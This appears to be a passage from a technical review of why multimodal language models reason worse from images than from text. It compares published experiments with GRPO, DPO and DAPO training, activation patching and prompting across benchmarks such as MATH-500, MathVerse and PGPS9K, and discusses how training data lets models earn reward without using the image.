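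Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 82.4% on rendered MATH-500 after GRPO, above its original text score of 75.5%. If its text accuracy didn't change, the model now does 6.9 points better with images than with text. If text accuracy rose by 11.5 points, as image accuracy did, the gap is as large as before. The gap-closure share is the same in both cases. By that measure, GRPO on typed problems closed 61% of the four models' combined gap on MATH-500, but training on text could easily have raised text accuracy more than image accuracy and widened the gap.

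Text accuracy probably did rise. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-VL-8B's averaged 985 on images with a standard deviation of 689, so some probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. GRPO training used the same limit, and the average fell to 889 afterwards. Learning to finish within the limit would also help with typed problems.

The paper does report text and image scores for three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Together with the untrained model, they show what complete measurements can reveal:

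| Model | MATH-500 text | MATH-500 images | Gap | BBH text | BBH images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 58.3% | 5.5 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 10.4 |
| R1-OneVision | 55.3% | 50.5% | 4.8 | 52.3% | 47.7% | 4.6 |
| Vision-SR1 | 38.0% | 34.1% | 3.9 | 52.8% | 51.9% | 0.9 |
| Perception-R1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 4.6 | 59.8% | 57.6% | 2.2 |

All three models have smaller gaps than the original model on both tests, but for different reasons. Perception-R1 improved on BBH in both formats, but more on images. R1-OneVision's BBH gap shrank almost entirely because its text accuracy fell. Vision-SR1 has the smallest gap on MATH-500 but by far the worst scores.

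When Lau and colleagues applied TIGER to Vision-SR1, its accuracy on MATH-500 images rose from 34.1% to 52.9%. The gap-closure share is about 480% because accuracy on the text versions was only 38.0% before TIGER. Image accuracy is still below the 58.3% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores without further training, so TIGER was mostly restoring an ability that earlier training had damaged. Text accuracy probably rose as well.

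The appendix partly makes up for the missing scores by reporting MathVerse results separately for mostly typed problems and for problems presented entirely in the picture. These results are only a rough substitute, because the mostly typed version still includes a diagram and states details that the other version shows only in the drawing.

| Model | Training | Mostly typed | All in the picture | Difference |
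|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 53.7% | 41.6% | 12.1 |
| | Supervised | 54.8% | 39.8% | 15.0 |
| | DPO | 53.0% | 40.6% | 12.4 |
| | GRPO, images | 56.9% | 43.0% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 66.5% | 36.9% | 29.6 |
| | Supervised | 70.8% | 51.4% | 19.4 |
| | DPO | 70.1% | 40.7% | 29.4 |
| | GRPO, images | 73.6% | 59.0% | 14.6 |

GRPO narrowed the difference by a large amount in only one of the four models, Qwen3-VL-8B. It halved the difference there while raising both scores, which is good evidence of real narrowing. DPO also raised both scores for that model but left the difference unchanged. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO raised both scores but widened the difference slightly. In the two smaller models, GRPO narrowed the difference by 2.1 points and 0.2 points.

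### Activations and patching

Lau and colleagues also looked for signs that training had made the backbone process images more like text. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B typed problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and recorded its internal vectors at the last token of each prompt. The main directions in which the two sets of vectors differ define what the paper calls the reasoning subspace. For a problem given as an image, with internal vector $h$, the activation is

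$$\text{RSA} = \frac{\lVert P h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in those directions. If $h = (3, 4)$ and the subspace is the first axis, the activation is $3/5 = 0.6$.

In a second analysis, the researchers patched the visual vectors from each trained model into the untrained one. All accuracies below are for MATH-500 images.

| Training | Activation | Untrained model with patched vectors | Trained model |
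|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Supervised | 0.317 | 74.0% | 77.1% |
| DPO | 0.321 | 73.9% | 76.9% |
| GRPO, typed | 0.356 | not reported | 79.3% |
| GRPO, images | 0.377 | 75.2% | 82.4% |

Activation was highest after GRPO on images, and the model was more likely to answer correctly on images with higher activation ($r$ between 0.37 and 0.43). But GRPO on typed problems raised activation two-thirds as much, so the increase mostly reflects something other than learning to use images. The subspace is built from the effect of an instruction to reason, and both kinds of GRPO may make the model more likely to reason. DPO raised accuracy by 6.0 points with almost no change in activation, so a model can improve without higher activation. The paper doesn't report activations for typed problems, so it doesn't show whether the image values moved closer to the text values.

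The patching results are stronger evidence because they come from an intervention. Patching the GRPO model's visual vectors into the untrained model raised its accuracy by 4.3 points, so training made the vectors more useful to an unchanged backbone. This increase is 37% of GRPO's 11.5-point gain. The rest must depend on other changes, such as how the backbone uses those vectors or writes its answer.

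The patched vectors from DPO and supervised training did nearly as well as those from GRPO, within about six problems out of 500. But on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the DPO vectors brought no gain, while the GRPO vectors brought 4.2 points. Patching in vectors from the control with typed problems would show whether the improvement required training on images.

### Do short answers explain the gap?

Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to models leaving out their reasoning when the input is an image. But Lau and colleagues found a gap even though responses to image and text inputs were nearly equal in length. InternVL3.5-1B and the two Qwen2.5 models wrote 2% to 5% fewer tokens with images than with text, and Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 4% more.

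The prompts account for much of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues asked only for a final answer inside tags, while Lau and colleagues typed an instruction to reason step by step in both formats. Qwen3-VL-8B took both tests:

| Test | Prompt | Text | Images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Asks for the answer only | 93.6% | 30.7% | 62.9 |
| GSM8K | Adds a request for steps, to the image only | 93.6% | 87.0% | 6.6 |
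| MATH-500 | Asks for steps in both formats | 75.5% | 70.9% | 4.7 |

Missing reasoning can explain 56 points of the GSM8K gap, but not the remaining 6 or so. The two diagnoses are therefore compatible for Qwen3-VL-8B. Sun and colleagues explain why the gap becomes so large when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, and Lau and colleagues study the gap that remains when it does.

The MathVerse results may reflect both effects. When the whole problem was in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B originally scored lower than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although it was 13 to 16 points ahead on the other versions. It seems to have again answered without reasoning when no question was typed, which might be why it was the only model in which GRPO narrowed the difference so much. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report response lengths for MathVerse.

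Prompts that ask only for an answer can also hide a gap. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about five points higher with images than with text on GSM8K, where the prompt asked only for an answer, but 5.5 points lower with images on MATH-500, where the prompt asked for reasoning.

Neither account covers every model. InternVL3-8B lost 35 points on GSM8K images without writing shorter responses. Lau and colleagues' length check isn't conclusive, because average length is a poor guide to how complete the reasoning is. In Sun and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to typed GSM8K problems averaged 94 words when correct and 521 when wrong. If images cause more errors, and wrong responses are longer, the errors could raise the average enough to hide shorter reasoning in other responses. Comparing the lengths of the responses to the typed and image versions of each problem would settle this.

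Prompts that go beyond asking for steps give mixed results. When Lau and colleagues told the models to describe the image in detail before solving the problem, Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 39.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 images, slightly above its text score. This contradicts their statement that the prompt still falls short of text. The other three barely changed. Hua and colleagues found that prompting strategies did not reduce the gap on TokenSwap. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which tests models on information that conflicts with what they learned in training, reports that step-by-step prompts had inconsistent effects on the difference between text and images.

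Lau and colleagues also gave the models the full typed problem together with its image. Accuracy was 1.9 to 7.6 points lower than with the typed problem alone. This drop is hard to explain by reading errors or missing information, because the models had the full text and could have ignored the image. In TokenSwap, blank images had almost no effect, so extra visual tokens alone probably don't cause the drop. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, since it introduced the typed problem as a description of the image. If the image itself is the cause, then an image of a problem can interfere with reasoning that the model would otherwise do correctly from the text.

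## Geometry problems: reinforcement learning that widens the gap

Lau and colleagues used GRPO on problems that the models had solved as text but not as images, but didn't report the trained models' scores on text. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports text and image scores on geometry problems before and after reinforcement learning. The gap between them more than doubled when the training text repeated what the figure showed, but shrank by more than half when the model had to read the figure.

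### Two versions of each problem

The problems come from PGPS9K, a set of about 9,000 plane-geometry questions with numerical answers. Every figure shows the lengths, angles and relations needed to solve the problem. In one example, a right triangle has a 24-unit side opposite a 30° angle, and the model must find the hypotenuse, $y$, which is 48. The full-text version describes the triangle in words and includes the figure. The figure-dependent version has the same figure, but its text is only an instruction to find $y$ from the conditions in the image.

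Most of the tests described so far replace text with an image. Here the image is always present, and the researchers remove the text that duplicates it. The gap therefore measures how much accuracy a model loses when it must get those facts from the figure. It doesn't compare text with images directly, because a model can also use the figure in the full-text version. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K arose because the model didn't write out its working, but that probably doesn't explain the gap here, since the prompt asks for reasoning in both versions.

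All ten models that Yao and colleagues tested did worse on the figure-dependent version, by 2.7 to 18.0 points. They write that stronger models tend to have larger gaps, but Qwen3-VL had the highest scores of the eight open models and the smallest gap. Apart from the 18.0-point gap, the two largest were GPT-5's and Gemma-3-4B's. GPT-5's 14-point gap is a difference of seven questions, because the researchers tested it on only 50.

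The training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewards correct answers and skips groups of responses that are all right or all wrong. DAPO uses no preference pairs, so the results are more relevant to post-training in general than to DPO.

### The gap after each kind of training

| Model | Trained on | Full text | Figure-dependent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No further training | 23.97% | 18.12% | 5.85 |
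| | Full-text problems | 62.08% | 44.80% | 17.28 |
| | Figure-dependent problems | 51.18% | 50.50% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No further training | 37.75% | 29.98% | 7.77 |
| | Full-text problems | 74.22% | 53.77% | 20.45 |
| | Figure-dependent problems | 63.42% | 60.40% | 3.02 |

The change in the gap is the gain on full-text problems minus the gain on figure-dependent ones. For the 7B model, the two kinds of training give

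$$36.47 - 23.79 = +12.68, \qquad 25.67 - 30.42 = -4.75$$

Accuracy on figure-dependent problems rose in both cases, and training on full-text problems produced 78% of the gain from training on figure-dependent ones. A developer who tested only on figure-dependent problems would have seen a 24-point improvement and missed the wider gap. The gap-closure share would not reveal it either, since it is 306% after full-text training and 391% after figure-dependent training.

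The gap widened partly because scores rose overall. If both scores double, so does the gap, even though the model keeps the same fraction of its accuracy without the text. Dividing each gap by full-text accuracy corrects for this. On that measure, full-text training widened the 7B model's gap from 21% to 28%, and the 3B model's only from 24% to 28%. Figure-dependent training cut the gaps to 5% and 1% respectively. The correction therefore weakens the evidence that full-text training does harm more than it weakens the evidence for figure-dependent training's advantage.

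The 7B model scored 6.6 points higher on figure-dependent problems after figure-dependent training than after full-text training, but 10.8 points lower on full-text problems. More than half of the difference between the two final gaps therefore comes from lower accuracy on full-text problems. A user who always types out the conditions would be better off with the model trained on full text, despite its 20-point gap.

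### Mixed, staged and self-distillation training

Yao and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both kinds of problem. Mixed training uses both kinds throughout, while staged training uses full-text problems in the first half and figure-dependent ones in the second.

Their third recipe adds self-distillation to training on full-text problems. The model writes an answer to the full-text version, and if the answer is correct, the researchers compare the model's predictions for each of its $T$ tokens with and without the text:

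$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,q_t\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction from the figure-dependent version and $q_t$ the prediction from the full-text version, after the same earlier tokens. Training moves $p_t$ towards $q_t$. SPIRAL's distillation makes a similar comparison, but on answers the model wrote from images. Yao and colleagues write that the loss makes the model cover the answers it favours when given the full text, but the printed formula mainly penalises the model for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the full-text version.

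The table gives the 7B model's results on PGPS9K and on MathVerse, which the researchers did not train on. The MathVerse columns average results for the versions with more of the problem in text and for those with more of it in the picture.

| Training | PGPS9K, full text | PGPS9K, figure-dependent | Gap | MathVerse, more text | MathVerse, more picture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.75% | 29.98% | 7.77 | 55.01% | 45.76% | 9.25 |
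| Full text, first stage only | 73.05% | 52.72% | 20.33 | 49.95% | 44.42% | 5.53 |
| Mixed | 70.10% | 65.65% | 4.45 | 54.93% | 48.33% | 6.60 |
| Staged | 70.60% | 66.30% | 4.30 | 56.95% | 50.60% | 6.35 |
| Self-distillation | 73.28% | 54.30% | 18.98 | 57.00% | 48.79% | 8.21 |
| Self-distillation, then figure-dependent | 73.42% | 67.87% | 5.55 | 53.76% | 48.55% | 5.21 |

On PGPS9K, mixed and staged training both beat training on figure-dependent problems alone, even when tested on figure-dependent problems (about 66% against 60%). The model evidently learned some reasoning from the full-text problems that it could apply to figures, much as hard text puzzles helped Park and colleagues' models with hard images. Staged training did slightly better than mixed training for the 7B model, but for the 3B model mixed training averaged 2.3 points higher on PGPS9K.

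Self-distillation alone hardly narrowed the gap. Nearly all the narrowing came from the figure-dependent stage that followed, and staged training left a slightly smaller gap without distillation than with it. Distillation did raise accuracy, by 2.8 points on full-text problems and 1.6 on figure-dependent ones.

The gains on MathVerse were much smaller. With staged training, the 7B model gained 36 points on figure-dependent PGPS9K problems but only 5 on the more pictorial versions of MathVerse. The recipe with the best PGPS9K scores, self-distillation followed by figure-dependent problems, lowered accuracy on the wordier MathVerse versions. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences between the figures explain the weaker results. PGPS9K marks parallel lines and equal lengths or angles with symbols, while MathVerse often leaves them for the model to infer, so a model may learn to read the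 symbols and struggle without them. They illustrate this explanation with a pair of figures but don't test it.

The widening didn't carry over to MathVerse either. The 7B model's MathVerse gap shrank after full-text training because accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the wordier versions and 1.3 on the more pictorial ones. The 3B model improved by about 14 points on both, and its gap narrowed from 7.0 to 6.2 points. So the main result holds for problems like those in the training set, but may not hold for geometry in general.

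One model in Yao and colleagues' comparison is an exception to their conclusion that standard training tends to widen the gap. Another team made VL-Rethinker-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on a broader set of visual questions. It scored higher than the original on both versions of both tests, and its gaps were smaller, at 4.4 points on PGPS9K and 8.1 on MathVerse.

### Other before-and-after comparisons

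Physics problems give a closer match between text and image. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 1,000 problems in four forms, ranging from text with no picture to a single picture containing the diagram and the handwritten question. They then used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 other physics problems that seemed to need their images, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them with reinforcement learning. A second run used the same problems with every image blacked out.

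| Training | Text only | All in the picture | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| With images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| With black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

The gap roughly doubled in both runs, but so did text accuracy. The model's accuracy on pictures was 65% of its accuracy on text before training, 59% after training with images and 62% after training with black images. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at physics in every format without much changing its ability to use pictures.

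MiMo-VL-7B had a smaller gap after reinforcement learning, but only because its accuracy on text fell more than its accuracy on images. For VISTA-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested one version from after supervised training and another from after reinforcement learning. Text accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.9%, and accuracy with the wording drawn as an image fell from 62.2% to 61.6%, so the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3. On 1,500 questions, the later model got about 39 fewer right from text and 9 fewer from images.

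*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that reinforcement learning can help with images. The team wrote a complete text description of the diagram in each of 926 geometry problems, then compared published models before and after training. Supervised training on text mainly improved accuracy on the descriptions, which fits TokenSwap's finding that plain-text examples widened the gap. When developers then added reinforcement learning on images, accuracy rose with both descriptions and diagrams, and most of the added benefit was in reading the diagrams. Without the text stage, reinforcement learning brought only modest gains in either form. These models come from different teams and were trained on different data, so factors other than the order of training could also explain the pattern.

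### Earning the reward without the image

Yao and colleagues argue that the gap widens because a model can earn its reward from the text alone when the text contains everything in the figure. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much trained models depend on images by removing them at test time or replacing them with black or white rectangles. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 visual questions. After GRPO, it averaged 62.0% on six benchmarks with images, 59.8% with rectangles and 58.3% with no image. After DAPO, the scores were 55.8%, 55.4% and 56.3%, in the same order.

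They conclude that reinforcement learning turns models into "blind reasoners". But they don't report how well the model does without images before this training, so the cause may instead be benchmark questions that can be answered without looking at them. One of their sample questions, on which statement about making ammonia is wrong, needs only basic chemistry. Another is to find the area of a shaded shape in a square. Without the picture, the model calculated 12.5 and, because this wasn't an option, chose 25, which was correct.

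An audit in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 46.5% of MathVerse's multiple-choice questions correctly with images and 39.4% without. Guessing would give 26.0%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing without the images.

Ye and colleagues also replaced the images with grey rectangles during training. They trained the 3B model with GRPO on Geometry3K, another set of geometry problems, and tested it with the real figures. Accuracy rose by 23.8 points after training with the figures and by 12.5 points after training with grey rectangles. For the 7B model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with the figures. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports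 that training with blank images raised accuracy.

These models still used images, however. When Ye and colleagues also removed the figures from the test, almost all of the gain disappeared. Training without figures had apparently taught the model to make better use of what it could already read from them. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results, in which accuracy on Geometry3K fell only from 40.2% to 34.1% without images. The teams used different model sizes and training data, and perhaps different question formats.

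Longer training did reduce one visual skill. In two runs of 400 steps with the real figures, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

### Problems that require the image

Ye and colleagues tested questions whose text does not reveal the answer. They generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Each plot has a copy with one change. In one pair, the lowest point moves from $(-1,-1)$ to $(6,-1)$, so the answer changes from −1 to 6 while the question stays the same. Without the image, the untrained 7B model earned the reward for a correct answer only 0.3% of the time.

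In 100 steps, GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on new 20-point plots from 42.5% to 87.5%, although no training plot had that many points. Training with grey rectangles produced essentially no gain in any of four runs.

The most informative run kept the images but added a caption to each prompt, from which the model could work out the answer. The plots, reward and amount of training were the same, and the model earned nearly all the available reward. Yet when the researchers tested it with images alone after 30 steps, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the model trained without captions. Adding text that made the image unnecessary had cut the gain by almost two-thirds. Yao and colleagues' full-text and figure-dependent problems show a similar contrast, but this comparison is more reliable because both models started from the same point and took the same test.

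Developers needn't train only on such problems. When a third of the training examples were plots and the rest were ordinary visual questions, the model's accuracy on the 20-point plots still rose by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 33.0 when it trained on plots alone. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same (50.9% before training and 51.9% after), whereas training on plots alone reduced it to 41.9%.

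Removing text helps only if the image contains what was removed. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination* found no clear advantage over blank images from deleting key conditions in the training questions, but only some of the images showed those conditions. Every figure in PGPS9K shows the removed conditions.

The model must also be able to get some answers right from the image, because GRPO needs groups that mix right and wrong responses. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses is mixed is

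$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With five responses, this is 41% when $p$ is 10% but only 1% when $p$ is 0.2%.

Those are Qwen3-VL-8B's starting scores on text and plain images in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies puzzles in which a model must draw a path through a grid and obey the symbols along the way. The researchers applied GRPO separately to three versions of the puzzles: text, a plain image, and a labelled image that prints coordinates in each cell and replaces the symbols with words.

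| Model | Text | Plain image | Labelled image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | 7.8% → 10.8% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 1.4% → 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 10.0% → 12.8% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 1.2% → 5.8% |

Training on the plain images produced no improvement, even though they contain everything needed to solve the puzzles and the model can't solve the puzzles without them. The gains on text are within the margin of error, so the clearest contrast is between plain and labelled images. Low starting accuracy can't fully explain this contrast, because the 4B model began at 1.4% on both. The reward may explain the rest. Kaesberg and colleagues describe it as depending on whether the path is valid (for example, unbroken and with the correct ends), which is easier to achieve than a correct solution. Across seven other models, 9% of paths were valid with plain images and about 48% with labelled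 ones, so the labels probably gave GRPO many more successes to learn from.

Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the gap therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the model can earn its reward without the image, provided that it can sometimes earn it with the image. Xiang and colleagues' results show why developers should measure this instead of judging it from the questions. GPT-5-mini had judged that their physics problems needed the images, but training with black images worked at least as well as training with the real ones. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the researchers also deleted training text, and the gain on MathVerse fell from about 27 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost nothing with all of it deleted. Even when a problem can't be solved without its figure, its answer options or familiar wording may let the model earn some reward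 by guessing. Developers could measure how often this happens by running the training problems through the model with blank images, as Ye and colleagues did.
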